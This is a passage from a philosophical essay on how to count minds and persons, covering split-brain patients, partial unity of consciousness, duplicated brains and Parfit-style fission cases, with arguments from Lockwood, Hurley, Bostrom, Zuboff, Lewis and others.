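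She also worries that saying the number is indeterminate encourages people to treat the patients as too muddled to understand and to stop looking at the details. But if the number has no definite answer, the details of what is and isn't unified are all there is to know. She thinks counting two thinkers captures a clear large-scale pattern in the patients, who have two sets of mental processes that are each well unified internally but only loosely unified with each other.

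Schechter says her worries are about adopting the approach rather than criticisms of the view itself. Her point about the pattern is the most substantial, though a description of the two sets and the links between them would convey it without any count. The point also applies best near the far end of the series, because halfway through Roelofs's joining of two brains, the pattern that makes "two" a natural description would be fading.

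*Counting subjects* (Gottlieb and Fischer, 2024) is mostly about whether an octopus might contain several subjects. It assumes without argument, against Nagel, that there is always an objective answer to how many subjects an animal has. If that answer has to be a whole number, the gradual series is a good reason to want an argument for the assumption. If it doesn't, the assumption conflicts with Nagel less than it seems to, since it could be an objective fact that neither "one" nor "two" is correct.

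### Partial unity

Lockwood suggested a different account of the middle of the series, in which no experience or relation between experiences has to be vague. As the surgeon cuts, the relations of togetherness between pairs of experiences disappear one by one. At some stage experience A goes together with B, and B with C, but A no longer goes with C, which is called partial unity. Lockwood says this helped him make sense of Nagel's idea that unity isn't all-or-nothing, which he had been inclined to dismiss as confused. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his 1989 book was the first to explicitly set out such a model for callosotomy patients.

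The philosopher Susan Hurley calls a consciousness strongly unified if every experience in it goes together with every other, and weakly unified if each goes together with at least one other. Lockwood noticed that her description of weak unity would fit even a patient with two wholly separate streams, because each experience would still go together with others in its own stream. His own definition requires any two simultaneous experiences to be linked by a chain of experiences, each of which goes together with the next. He takes a single subject to be one whose simultaneous experiences are all linked at least this well.

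Partial unity makes the change in experience gradual, but it doesn't by itself make the number of subjects change gradually. On the narrow definition, there are two subjects as soon as the first pair of experiences stops being unified. If a subject is instead whatever a chain of unified pairs connects, there is one until the last link breaks, so the two definitions disagree about every stage in between. The chain definition gives the plausible answer of one subject for Massive Overlap, but it also counts the aliens in Tiny Overlap as one subject because they both hear the same motor.

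Lockwood thought some actual patients might have partial unity. In one well-known experiment, researchers flashed a mildly pornographic picture to a patient's right hemisphere. Both sides of the patient showed embarrassment, but the side that could talk couldn't explain it. Lockwood suggested that the embarrassment arose mainly below the cortex. A single feeling might then have been experienced together with the thoughts in each hemisphere, although the two hemispheres' thoughts were not experienced together. Similarly, if Anna's doorbell had rung at ten o'clock, the sound might have been experienced together with her brother's message and also with the dog, while nobody experienced the message and the dog together.

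Hurley discusses an invented patient, based on cases that the neuropsychologist Justine Sergent reported, who has a 6 on the left and a 7 on the right. Neither hemisphere can reliably say whether the numbers are the same or different, yet both can report that the number on the left is lower. The awareness that the left number is lower seems to go together with seeing the 6 and with seeing the 7, which don't go together with each other. (The psychologist Anthony Marcel, in *What is Relevant to the Unity of Consciousness?*, a commentary on Hurley's paper, cautions that it is often very difficult for one discipline to treat another's findings appropriately.)

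The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes partial unity as a more promising explanation of callosotomy patients' mixed results than its rivals. Partial unity allows the hemispheres to share some information but not all of it. Because it comes in degrees, a patient's mind could also be more unified in daily life than in the laboratory. Even so, few philosophers have adopted the view.

Hurley's main difficulty with partial unity is that two similar experiences would look the same as one shared experience. If each hemisphere had its own awareness that the left number is lower, the patient would say and do exactly the same things as if the hemispheres shared one, and nothing in the content of the experiences could show whether there were two or one. Lockwood accepted this, and by 1994 he was agnostic about the embarrassed patient, though he still found partial unity the more attractive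 interpretation if it made sense at all.

She also accused him of inferring the structure of the patient's experience from that of the brain. A half-divided brain needn't have a half-divided consciousness. Hurley imagined someone born without a corpus callosum whose hemispheres had always communicated through channels outside the brain, well enough that the person behaved normally. Why should nerve fibres be able to unify experiences when these channels can't?

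Lockwood answered that if consciousness depends only on what goes on inside the head, its unity presumably does too. He added that if external signals were enough, conjoined twins whose bodies are joined near the head should be able to have at least a weakly unified consciousness without any connection between their brains. He thought this absurd but acknowledged that someone else might accept it.

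Bayne rejects the idea that a patient has two copies of the same experience. He identifies an experience by its subject, content and time, so one subject can't have two identical feelings of embarrassment at once. He argues that telling them apart by their location in the brain would break the connection between what an experience is like and what people can learn about it by introspection. If the patient is a single subject, this seems to help Lockwood, because it leaves one feeling of embarrassment for the two hemispheres to share.

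But Bayne also rejects partial unity. He and the philosopher Barry Dainton have both objected that we can't imagine what it would be like. Opponents of partial unity admit that failing to imagine something is weak evidence that it's impossible, so a better version of the objection says that nothing would even *count* as imagining it. Schechter replied in a 2014 paper that nothing would count as imagining, from a single point of view, what it's like to have two separate streams either. By this standard, philosophers could rule out two streams in a callosotomy patient without looking at any evidence, which she thinks is unacceptable.

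An opponent could answer that we can at least imagine two separate streams one after the other, but we can imagine partial unity that way too, picturing the embarrassment first with the thoughts in one hemisphere and then with those in the other. This leaves out only that the embarrassment is the same both times, which Hurley's argument suggests no act of imagination could show. Lockwood never fully convinced himself. He wrote that being partially unified might be like being "my own absent-minded self, only more so".

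Schechter later came to reject partial unity for these patients, for a different reason. If there are independent grounds for thinking that a patient contains two subjects, a shared experience would belong to both. She holds that an experience's identity depends partly on whose it is, so two subjects can't have the very same experience.

A principle that Gottlieb and Fischer use leads to the same problem. They take two simultaneous experiences to belong to the same subject exactly when they go together. Suppose each experience also has only one subject. If experience A goes together with B, and B with C, then all three have the same subject. A and C must therefore go together too, so partial unity is impossible. A defender of partial unity must either let B belong to two subjects or let one subject have simultaneous experiences that don't go together.

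Letting B belong to two subjects isn't obviously incoherent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if subjects depend on physical processes, two subjects might overlap physically, and the overlapping part might be enough to produce an experience they share. The Hogan twins, whose brains are joined, may be a real example. Whether an experience can have two owners is close to the question that partial unity was supposed to help answer. Studying callosotomy patients can't settle it, because two matching experiences would produce the same behaviour as one shared experience.

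### The welfare of overlapping minds

Whether two subjects can share an experience also matters morally, because the shared experience might be a pain. Javier-Castellanos raised a version of this problem in *Should the Number of Overlapping Experiencers Count?*, and Roelofs and the philosopher Jeff Sebo later took it up in *Overlapping Minds and the Hedonic Calculus* (2024). They observe that if two subjects share a toothache and hardly anything else, it seems that the pain should count twice, as it would for two strangers. But counting it twice seems wrong if they share nearly everything, since there is barely a second sufferer. Roelofs and Sebo suggest that both judgments can be right if how good or bad an experience is depends on what else the subject is experiencing. When two subjects have little else in common, the toothache makes two very different overall experiences worse, but as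 they come to share nearly everything, it makes little more than one overall experience worse. On an approach like this, the importance of a pain needn't suddenly double when a surgeon cuts one more fibre, even if the number of subjects does.

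## Two copies of a mind that run in step and then differ

Dividing a brain, in surgery or in a thought experiment, separates two connected parts that already hold different contents. Philosophers have also imagined the reverse, in which two systems exchange no signals but go through exactly the same states until some difference arises. These cases test whether a difference in content can by itself turn one mind into two.

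### A spare brain and a scattered one

Dennett's *Where Am I?* (1978) is a comic story in which the Pentagon sends him underground to recover a warhead whose radiation harms only brains. Surgeons first move his brain, which he names Yorick, to a vat in Houston and connect it to his body by radio. Technicians also build a computer program called Hubert that copies the brain's processing and runs at the same speed. Hubert receives the same signals as Yorick, and for weeks the two simultaneously produce identical outputs. Only one of them controls the body at a time, and Dennett carries a switch that he can flip between them in mid-sentence without feeling any change.

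He worries that somebody might attach the spare to another body. "Then (if not before) there would be two people," he writes, which leaves open whether there are two already. (He also wonders which of them would be him, a separate question.)

At the end Dennett flips the switch in front of an audience, and another speaker takes over, shouting with relief. About two weeks earlier, the two systems had drifted slightly out of step. From then on, the same signals reached systems in slightly different states, which made the states differ more and more. The new speaker has spent those two weeks hearing his own voice say things he didn't mean, while the Dennett in control didn't know he existed.

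The speaker says the drift destroyed his "illusion" of controlling the body. If it was an illusion, he must already have been a separate mind before the drift, so there were two minds all along. But if one mind had been running in both systems, that mind really was in control until they drifted apart. Asking before the drift wouldn't have settled which was true, since both systems would have given the same answer and only one could speak.

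Yorick and Hubert each contain all the machinery of a mind, whereas Zuboff's *The Story of a Brain* (1981) concerns one brain in pieces. Scientists keep a dying man's brain in a bath and stimulate it so that its neurons fire as they would during pleasant experiences. One night a drunken watchman splits it into its two hemispheres. The scientists consider joining the halves with wires or radio, but the signals would arrive slightly late. So they fit each half with a cartridge that plays a recording of the impulses the other half would have sent. The halves can now sit in different laboratories, and the scientists soon decide that the two halves don't need to run on the same day.

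One of them, Cassander, accepts that a brain can have experiences without a body, but he keeps objecting that a single experience may require its parts to be close together, or at least to affect one another. His colleagues ask how a hemisphere could detect where its impulses come from, since its neurons fire the same way in either case.

Ten centuries later, every neuron has its own bath and its own attendant. An attendant named Spoilar works out that if only the pattern matters, one neuron of each type firing once would be enough for every possible experience, and that the neurons in people's heads are already doing this. The project is therefore pointless. And if experience requires so little, having experiences gives him no reason to believe that brains exist. The only way he sees to avoid this conclusion is to accept that Cassander was partly right.

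### One mind in two places

In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) calls the two possible answers about copies duplication and unification. Duplication is the view that two brains in identical conscious states have two streams of experience. If this view is right and a program can be conscious, Yorick and Hubert had separate experiences from the start, and the drift only made them distinguishable. Unification is the view that there is one stream with two physical bases, so a second stream would begin only when a difference arose.

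Zuboff argues for Unification in *One Self* (1990) with an example he thought of in 1961. A scientist puts your brain at one end of an operating table and an exact duplicate at the other. He feeds both the signals your brain would have received anyway, so it still seems to you that you are reading. Then he swaps a quarter of your brain for the matching quarter of the duplicate, without disturbing the activity in either. It seems that you stay where you are. He swaps the remaining quarters one at a time, and no swap seems more likely to move you than the one before.

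By the end, all the material that was on the left is on the right. If the scientist had picked up the two brains and exchanged them, you would say that you had moved. Both procedures produce the same arrangement and differ only in how they do it. Zuboff doubts that this difference could determine which end of the table you are at. He concludes that you were at both ends from the beginning, having a single experience. Similarly, a shop with two copies of *Huckleberry Finn* contains only one novel and one Huck, who survives if a copy burns.

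Two identical ships that swapped planks a quarter at a time would raise much the same puzzle, and nobody would conclude that there had been only one ship. Zuboff thinks the cases differ because a brain can be half the original one but a subject can't. Anyone who thinks identity can be a matter of degree will reject that premise. Bostrom's simpler reply is that at every stage there are two lumps of working brain, each with its own stream of experience, whether we describe them as changing places or exchanging their matter.

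Zuboff also argues from luck. On the ordinary view, you exist only because particular matter took a particular form, which was extremely unlikely. Your existence took less luck if any matter would have done. He compares this to finding a thousand coins on the floor, all heads up, and inferring that each has two heads. But that inference works because a thousand heads would strike any observer, whereas your existence is striking only to you, and anyone born in your place could have argued the same way. Zuboff replies that the match of matter and form was special for you whether or not it ever occurred. This treats you as if you had bet on the outcome in advance, which a defender of the ordinary view would deny.

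Zuboff also came to reject the idea, which Unification seems to imply, that a second subject begins when the copies first differ. Suppose one brain registers a jab in the back and the other a familiar voice. Zuboff says you experience both, though not together. In his view, an experience is yours because of its immediacy for whoever is having it. All experience has that immediacy, so everyone who has ever been conscious is the same subject. But he agrees that nobody experiences the jab together with the voice, so on the narrow definition there are two subjects. Because the single subject he describes never divides, we can't use his theory to tell when a mind has become two.

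The philosopher Paul Tappenden does give a time for the split, which is when a difference between the two copies' surroundings reaches the mind they share. *Everettian theory as pure wave mechanics plus a no-collapse probability postulate* (Tappenden 2019) is mainly about the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which an observer splits when a measurement has several outcomes. It proposes that a mind is related to brains roughly as a sentence is related to its written copies. If matched bodies stand in two identical rooms, there is one subject, Diana, whose mind spans both. Someone puts a left glove in a box in one room and its partner in an identical box in the other. Diana weighs what seems to her to be a single box and finds the weight of one glove. Although the boxes' contents differ from the start, she splits only when she opens the box, into a subject who finds a left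 glove and a subject who finds a right one.

The rooms could be in different galaxies. *Relativistic Implications for Physical Copies of Conscious States* (2020) quotes Tappenden asking how duplicates so far apart could share a mind, when relativity leaves no absolute fact about which of their states are simultaneous. Tappenden answers that they don't need a causal connection. The paper itself argues that a person's experience can't continue in both of two copies too far apart for any signal to pass between them. That argument bears most directly on Zuboff's claim that you would experience both the jab and the voice, since Tappenden already holds that nobody has both experiences once the copies differ.

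### Two minds before any difference

Bostrom defends Duplication partly by pointing to the consequences of Unification, which counts identical experiences as one. If someone copied a brain in severe pain, Unification implies that the copy would add no pain, so pain would be no reason not to make it. The universe may also well be infinite, in which case chance would produce every possible human brain state somewhere. Under Unification, nobody could then cause any additional pain or pleasure, because all of it would exist anyway.

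He makes a similar argument about evidence. Physicists find that the radiation left over from the early universe has a temperature of about 2.7 kelvin. In an infinite universe, some observers with faulty equipment will measure 3.1 kelvin whatever the true temperature is. The reading of 2.7 is good evidence because, if it's correct, far more observers will get it. But if identical experiences count only once, that larger number of observers no longer supports the reading.

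Bostrom adds that, if Unification is true, your brain might start producing experience at 10:32 tonight, when it enters a state that exists nowhere else, and stop two minutes later. This objection is weaker, because a defender of Unification can say that every brain in the right state has the experience, just as every copy of a novel contains the story.

Tappenden's theory also suggests a reply about evidence. He imagines one subject spanning many matching universes, who splits when a measurement comes out one way in 70 percent of them and another way in the rest. He gives these results probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. The number of copies can therefore affect what someone should expect, even if the copies share a mind. Someone might also weight pains by the number of copies. But Bostrom says the dispute is more than verbal because it has implications for ethics and evidence. A form of Unification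 that counted every copy for both purposes would be hard to tell from Duplication.

*Friendly thoughts on thoughtful friendliness* (2023) sides with Duplication about persons. After a scan, Bob has two conscious replicas. They are identical at first, but later experiences as slight as seeing a 0 or a 1 will distinguish them. The paper says the straightforward description is that there was one person before the replication and there are two now.

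If there are two streams before any difference arises, something else must start the second one. To find out what, Bostrom imagines a conscious program running on a computer made of copper wires, and splits the computer lengthwise in four steps:

1. Current flows along each wire.
2. He imagines a plane running along the middle of the wire, with no current crossing it.
3. He slides a thin sheet of insulation into that plane.
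4. He cuts through the insulation and moves the halves far apart.

He does the same to the memory and the logic gates, and ends up with two computers running the same program. Imagining a plane can't create a mind, and moving apart two halves that are already independent shouldn't either, so the second stream must begin when the insulation goes in. No current was crossing between the halves, so the insulation leaves every signal unchanged. But before it was added, current blocked in the upper half of a wire would have flowed around the block through the lower half. Afterwards each half would run on its own, and the two could respond to different inputs.

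*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) lists this as a challenge to the theory that running the right computation is enough for consciousness, because some people find it hard to believe that such a slice could double an experience. Percy and Gomez-Emilsson describe a version with a computer made of water.

Bostrom's test also gives Cassander a better argument. A cartridge plays the same impulses whatever the other hemisphere does, so the halves become independent as soon as recordings replace live signals, even if every neuron fires exactly as before. His colleagues were right that neither hemisphere could detect the change, but that doesn't show there was still only one experience, because the halves of Bostrom's computer can't detect the insulation either.

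### Fractions of an experience

Bostrom then makes the separation gradual. If he insulates a few components at a time, longer and longer stretches of the stream exist twice, but each stretch is either fully doubled or not doubled at all. Insulation that lets signals through at random is more puzzling. He illustrates this with a single computer whose logic gates are unreliable. A gate might give the correct output with a probability of 0.99. He supposes that on one run every gate happens to respond correctly.

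If the gates were perfectly reliable, this run would produce the experience. If they were completely random, the same sequence would be a coincidence and, Bostrom thinks, would produce no experience. There is no obvious cut-off in between. He also cannot say that part of the experience is missing, since every part depends on equally unreliable gates. He concludes that the amount of experience can vary while its character stays the same, so a system might have, for example, 0.85 of a mind. Three tenths of a pain would feel exactly like a whole one, but there would be less of it, in the same sense that there is less pain when one person has a headache than when two people have identical ones.

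Schwitzgebel and Nelson cite Bostrom's view as similar to theirs, but his fractions don't depend on experiences being only partly had together. He also allows that it might be indeterminate whether the computer is running the program, in which case the fraction would describe the situation more precisely.

The insulation and unreliable-gate cases both assume that what a system would have done affects what it experiences now. This is reasonable for computation, because a list of states that happens to match a calculation isn't a calculation. It is harder to accept for pain, since it implies that two runs could be physically alike at every step and still contain different amounts of pain because of failures that never happened. Someone who thinks experience depends only on what actually occurs will reject the fractions and need another account of when the sliced computer becomes two minds.

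### Three rooms and three shades of grey

Tappenden raises a problem for his own view, though he considers it an oddity and not quite a paradox. Three identical rooms contain matched bodies, and a single subject, Triana, spans all three. Each room then receives a grey sample, dark in one, medium in another and light in the third. People can barely tell dark from light, and can't tell medium from either.

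When Triana looks, she can't remain one subject, because dark and light are noticeably different. Tappenden says she splits into two subjects, one with the brains in the dark and medium rooms and the other with the brains in the medium and light rooms. The brain in the medium room therefore belongs to both. To explain this, he suggests that a range of slightly different mechanisms can support the same mind, and that the medium brain falls within the range for each subject.

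The difficulty is that being the same mind should be transitive. If the dark brain has the same mind as the medium one, and the medium one has the same mind as the light one, then the dark and light brains should share a mind as well. Being too similar to tell apart isn't transitive, so it can't sort the brains into separate groups. Other rules give other numbers:

| When brains share a mind | Minds before the samples appear | Minds afterwards |
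|---|---|---|
| When no two of them differ noticeably (Tappenden) | 1 | 2, sharing the medium brain |
| When a chain of unnoticeable differences links them | 1 | 1 |
| When they would respond identically to everything | 1 | 3 |
| Never (Duplication) | 3 | 3 |

Linking the brains by a chain gives a single mind that sees dark and light without being able to compare them, which defeats the purpose of splitting minds by their content. Requiring identical responses is more promising. If someone carried a light sample into the other two rooms, the person with the dark sample would see a difference, but the person with the medium one wouldn't. So the dark and medium brains would respond differently, even though nobody could tell their own samples apart side by side.

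But under that rule, minds split very easily. In Dennett's story, a second mind would begin with the first tiny mismatch that could affect any later response, perhaps well before either system had a thought the other lacked. Under Tappenden's rule, it would begin later, when a difference first became noticeable, consciously or not. But "noticeable" is unclear here, because someone has to see two greys to find out whether they are distinguishable, and each person sees only one sample.

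Tappenden's rule gives a clear enough count for two brains, but the count becomes stranger with more. Suppose there are a hundred brains, each in a room of a different shade, and people can tell any two shades apart unless they are neighbours. The rule then gives 99 subjects, each with two brains, and all but the two end brains belong to two subjects. Duplication gives a hundred subjects, one for each brain. This simpler count is an advantage, though Bostrom's example of unreliable computers shows that Duplication doesn't guarantee whole numbers either.

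### Hemispheres are not copies

Because of the crossed wiring, the two hemispheres never hold identical contents. So even on Unification, a match between them can't be the reason they are one mind. If they are one mind, it's because they are connected.

This changes when Anna's second mind would begin. In the version where the screen and the window stay blank until half past nine, her halves already have different experiences from nine o'clock. One sees a blank screen on the right and the other a blank window on the left. These experiences don't conflict, but nothing now joins them. If each half is still conscious, Unification and Duplication therefore both imply that there are two subjects from nine, before the message and the dog appear. The two views differ on Yorick and Hubert, but on both, the loss of signals is enough to give Anna a second mind.

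Bostrom mentions callosotomy patients only in a footnote. He says that people consider whether these patients have two minds because their hemispheres seem to have different experiences. On his view, such a difference would be evidence of a second mind but would not create it.

But his test for the copper computer doesn't apply to hemispheres without changes. The halves of the computer count as one system as long as current *could* cross between them, even if none does. The lack of current makes no difference to them, because each half already has everything the other has. If Anna's callosum were intact but carried nothing for an hour, her left hemisphere would still know nothing about the dog. The mere possibility of a signal doesn't seem enough for her to see the dog and read the message together.

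Zuboff considers a similar case, adapted from one of Parfit's. You can press a button that anaesthetises your corpus callosum for the evening, and you arrange for one hemisphere to hear a wonderful concert while the other studies something dreary. Zuboff says you will enjoy the concert and also suffer through the studying, but you won't experience the two together. He may be right about who has these experiences, but they still form two separate sets, which is what we count under the narrow definition.

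Unification also has the odd consequence that if Yorick and Hubert returned to exactly the same state after their two weeks apart, they would again be one mind, even though no signal had passed between them. To match, they would have to lose or share every memory that distinguished them. If both forgot those two weeks, nobody would remember how miserable the speaker had been. Anna's reunion at noon is different, because signals pass between her halves and she remembers both the message and the dog.

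## Each half in its own body: the fission cases

Anna's two halves share one body whatever happens to her mind between nine and noon, so it is natural to keep talking about one person. To remove this complication, philosophers have imagined giving each half of a brain its own body. They call the division of one person into two fission. Afterwards there clearly seem to be two people, and philosophers mostly disagree about which of them, if either, is the original, as with Hobbes's second ship. Their answers also imply very different dates for when the second person began.

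### My Division

The philosopher David Wiggins (1967) was the first to discuss such a case at length. In the best-known version, which Parfit calls My Division, Parfit himself is the patient. He starts from easier cases. If surgeons moved his healthy brain into the body of an identical twin whose own brain was beyond saving, Parfit thinks he would plainly survive, just as people survive heart transplants. People have also survived strokes and injuries that disabled one hemisphere, so he should survive if surgeons moved one of his hemispheres into the twin's body and destroyed the other.

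In My Division, both halves of Parfit's brain survive. He imagines that he is one of identical triplets. His body is dying, and his brothers Jack and Bill have fatal brain injuries. A surgeon puts half of his brain into Jack's body and half into Bill's. Two men wake up, and each believes he is Parfit, seems to remember Parfit's life and has Parfit's character. We can call the man in Jack's body Lefty and the man in Bill's Righty, the names the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses in a similar case.

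Parfit assumes that his two hemispheres are equally capable, that surgeons can connect them to new nerves, and that they can also divide the lower brain. He expects that nobody will ever be able to divide the lower brain without damaging it. That would be a problem because a hemisphere that loses its connections to the lower brain seems to fall into something like sleep. Other versions of the case avoid the problem by attaching each hemisphere to the recipient's own lower brain. Parfit regards the obstacles as merely technical, because he thinks the strangest part, one stream of consciousness becoming two, has already happened in callosotomy patients. Bayne and Nagel would disagree with him about the patients. But the thought experiment doesn't depend on who is right about them, since two men in different rooms with half a brain each would hardly share one stream.

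### Both, one or neither

The patient cannot survive as both men. If he were both Lefty and Righty, they would be the same person, but Lefty can be asleep while Righty is playing the piano. The Stanford Encyclopedia makes the same point by counting. If the patient is both men, he is the only person in the story, yet the story contains at least two.

Parfit allows that a briefly divided mind in one body might belong to one person, but he thinks it stretches the idea too far to call Lefty and Righty one person with a divided mind and two bodies, each living a separate life. If the men lived at opposite ends of the earth, forgot what each other looked like, and met years later for a game of tennis, we would have to say that one person was playing against himself without knowing it. Parfit also questions the suggestion that the two men together make up the patient, as the Pope's three crowns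 together make one crown. He asks whether it would be murder, suicide or both if they fought a duel and one of them died, and how many people would be left.

The patient might survive as just one of the two men, but nothing favours either, since each has an equally good half of the brain and the same memories. Performing the operation wouldn't help us find out, because both men would sincerely claim to be the patient.

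The remaining answer is that he is neither, and the operation ends his existence. But he would have survived if only one transplant had worked, so Parfit asks how a double success could be a failure.

In *Personal identity and division*, the philosopher Jeff Speaks (2018) uses numbers to show how odd this is. Suppose that each transplant has a 0.6 chance of working, and you can have one hemisphere transplanted or both. If you have both done, the chance that at least one works is 0.84. But if a double success means you no longer exist, you survive only when exactly one works, which has a chance of 2 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.48. That is lower than the 0.6 chance with a single transplant, so someone who cared only about their own continued existence should refuse the second. Hardly anyone would refuse it, for themselves or for someone they loved.

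### A rival in the next ward

Many philosophers nevertheless accept that the patient is neither man. They hold that a later person is you only if he is psychologically continuous with you and nobody else is at the same time. On this no-branching rule, the patient ceases to exist at the division, and Lefty and Righty both begin to exist then. The best argument for the rule is that one person can be continuous with two later people but can't be identical to both, so anyone who thinks that continuity keeps a person in existence needs some way to exclude the branching cases.

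The philosopher Bernard Williams had raised the problem ten years before Wiggins's book, in a passage that Futility Closet's *Guy Incognito* (2011) reproduces. A man called Charles claims to remember the life of Guy Fawkes, and everything historians can check turns out to be right, which might suggest that he is Fawkes come back to life. Williams pointed out that the same thing could happen to Charles's brother Robert at the same time, and they couldn't both be Fawkes. He concluded that psychological continuity can't be what makes someone the same person.

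A defender of the no-branching rule can say that Charles is Fawkes as long as Robert isn't affected too. Williams objected that whether a later person is me should depend only on how he and I are related, not on what happens to somebody else. He added that something as important as identity shouldn't depend on a trivial fact.

Parfit illustrates the objection with his brothers. Suppose a surgeon puts half of the brain into Jack's body, but somebody drops the other half on a concrete floor on the way to Bill. According to the no-branching rule, the patient wakes up in Jack's body, but would have woken up in neither body if nobody had dropped the other half. Baber (2015), in *Occasional Identity or Occasional Reference?*, makes a similar point about an amoeba that loses half of its cytoplasm and grows back. The amoeba has survived, and this shouldn't depend on whether the other half became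 an amoeba too.

The rule has even stranger results if the transplants happen on different days. Suppose Lefty wakes up on Monday and Righty on Friday. From Monday to Friday the patient is alive in Jack's body, and on Friday he ceases to exist and a new person takes his place there, though nobody in Jack's ward, including the man in the bed, notices a change.

Williams thought that personal identity requires a continuous body. Bodies could in principle divide too, but he replied that such a split would be part of the body's history, so anyone who traced it fully would find the split. This doesn't help much with My Division, where Jack's body holds the same half-brain whatever happens to Bill. Parfit considers a rule on which a later person is you only if he has more than half of your brain. This would meet Williams's demand, because two people can't both have more than half. But whether you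 lived or died would then depend on a few cells. And someone who lost the use of slightly more than half of his brain, with no effect on his mental life, would have died and left an exact replica in his place.

Robert Nozick let a person's identity depend on whether rivals exist. On his theory, a later person is you if he continues you closely enough and more closely than anyone else does. Slors (2004), in *The Closest Continuer View Revisited*, explains that this theory rules out fission for persons while allowing it for human beings. He defends the theory as a solution to a problem that theories without a comparison to rivals can't solve. The theory also fits how we usually treat groups. If three players leave an orchestra to start a trio, the orchestra continues, but if the orchestra split into equal halves, we might well say that it had ended.

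On Nozick's theory, the patient in My Division is neither of the two men, because they continue him equally well. But if Righty had forgotten some telephone numbers that Lefty remembered, the patient could be Lefty, and Righty would be a new person. Whether the patient survives can therefore depend on a trivial difference, which Williams thought a theory of identity shouldn't allow.

### Two people from the start

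David Lewis agreed that nobody can become two people, and inferred that there must have been two all along. He thought of a person as a long series of brief stages. Two people can share stages, as two roads can share a stretch before they fork. Lefty and Righty shared every stage before the operation, which only separated them. As *All the World's a Stage* explains, Lewis held that two stages are psychologically continuous exactly when they belong to some one person. This lets him say that continuity and identity both matter, and that no one has to die when a brain divides. Merricks, in *Fission and Personal Identity over Time*, adds that if people do have stages like these, fission does not threaten the idea that questions about identity always have definite answers.

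Parfit objected that Lewis's view doesn't give people the survival they want. Suppose Lefty dies soon after the operation while Righty lives for many years. Before the operation, both of them wanted to survive. Lewis's account implies that Lefty had what matters, because the stage he was then sharing belonged to a person with a long future, even though that person was Righty.

In *Postscripts to "Survival and Identity"*, Lewis (1983) replied that Lefty couldn't have wanted Lefty in particular to survive. A single shared stage did the thinking for both men, so it couldn't want one thing for Lefty and another for Righty. The most it could want was "let us survive", which might mean that at least one should survive or that both should. If the stage wanted both to survive, Righty didn't get what he wanted either, although he clearly had what matters. So Lewis thinks the desire that counts is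 for at least one to survive, and Righty's long life satisfies it.

He supports this with an insurance scheme from a science-fiction novel. A company records your mind from time to time, and if you die in an accident, it plays the latest recording into the blank brain of a new body. Anyone who would be content with this scheme mainly wants at least one of the people involved to survive.

The reply is less convincing for people who don't expect to divide. They think "let me survive", and Lewis says this wish rests on a false assumption and can't be satisfied if they are going to divide. He therefore attributes the plural wish to everyone, including them, although we seldom have it in mind. He compares it to your present wish not to suffer some torture too fiendish to imagine. That seems like a lot to attribute to people just to save a theory.

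A more common objection is that Lewis's view makes the number of people in a room today depend on what surgeons do next year. Lewis can reply that the number of roads here may depend on whether there's a fork ten miles away. The reply is reasonable, but it suggests that he isn't counting points of view. By his own account, the two people have exactly the same thoughts before the operation, so on the narrow definition of a subject, they are one subject until their experiences separate. Even if the second person exists before the operation, as Lewis holds, the second subject still begins at the division.

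### A hidden fact, or just an organ transplant

If each person has an indivisible soul, there may be a right answer that nobody can discover. The Philosophers' Magazine's *Summary of Are We Bodies or Souls?* gives one of the philosopher Richard Swinburne's arguments for this view. A mad surgeon tells Alexandra that he will put her left hemisphere into Alex's head and her right hemisphere into Sandra's, then kill whichever of the two resulting people she chooses. She wants to live. If there is no truth about which of them she'll be, her choice can't affect whether she survives. Swinburne thinks there surely could be such a truth, just as there is a truth about whether a patient survives ordinary brain surgery.

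He also argues that Alexandra can't survive partly as Alex and partly as Sandra. Suppose Alexandra knows that Alex will win a million dollars and Sandra will be tortured. If she were partly both, she should expect an experience that is partly pleasant and partly unpleasant. But nobody will have that experience, because Alex's will be wholly pleasant and Sandra's wholly unpleasant. This is a good argument against partial identity, but it doesn't refute Parfit's account of My Division, in which the patient isn't even partly identical with either man but has the relation that matters to each of them in full.

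The main difficulty for the soul view is that nothing could show where the soul went. Each survivor would remember being Alexandra and believe that she still was. Parfit grants that a soul might go one way at random, as some physicists say particles do, but says we would have no evidence that it had survived at all. The other survivor would presumably need a new soul, and its arrival would be just as undetectable. So the theory makes sense of Alexandra's fear but does not help her choose.

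Animalists reject all these accounts because they think each of us is a living organism, and an organism's survival doesn't usually depend on continuity of thought. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, this implies that moving your brain into another head is like moving your liver, and you would stay behind with an empty skull. In My Division, the patient would therefore die with his body. If Jack's and Bill's bodies stayed alive throughout, the operation would create no new people. Lefty would be Jack, with half of a donated brain and false memories of his brother's life, and Righty would be Bill.

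The best argument for animalism is that the animal in your chair seems to be conscious and intelligent. If you are something else, two thinkers are reading this sentence, and it's hard to see how you could know which one you are. You also seem to have been a foetus once, though you have no psychological continuity with one.

Most people find it hard to believe that they would stay behind while somebody else left with all of their memories and plans. Animalists generally admit this is a serious objection, but some offer a case that weakens it. Suppose a tumour will kill you unless doctors replace your brain with a donor's, which has none of your memories. It isn't obvious that you couldn't survive this, and if you might, it isn't obvious that you would go wherever your old brain went. Some recent animalists instead say that a transplant cuts the organism down to the size of its brain and then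 gives it a new body. But they would presumably have to explain what happens when surgeons cut an organism down to two half-brains.

Madden, in *Personal Identity and the Self*, discusses conjoined twins and the surgery that separates the hemispheres as further cases that philosophers have considered problematic for animalism, even though neither involves a transplant. An animalist can say that Anna was one person at eleven o'clock because she was one organism, but this doesn't tell us how many subjects there were.

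### Why Parfit thinks identity isn't what matters

Parfit accepts that the patient will be neither Lefty nor Righty, but denies that this is anything like death. To regard it as death, he says, is "to confuse two with zero". He imagines a drug that would double someone's years of life, which the person refuses because he thinks taking it would kill him. Division also provides twice as many years, except that they run at the same time.

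Parfit puts the argument in a formula, PI = R + U. PI is personal identity, R is psychological connectedness or continuity with the right kind of cause, and U is the fact that R holds with only one future person. In ordinary life R and U hold together, so we never have to ask which of them we care about. In My Division, R holds between the patient and each of the two resulting men, Lefty and Righty, so U is missing. Parfit argues that Righty's existence can't much change what the patient's relation to Lefty is like in itself, and so can't remove most of that relation's value. If R without U is nearly as good as R with U, then what matters is R rather than identity.

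This also gives Williams something close to what he wanted. The patient's relation to the man in Jack's body contains what matters, whether or not the other half survives. The other half's survival affects only whether we can call that relation identity.

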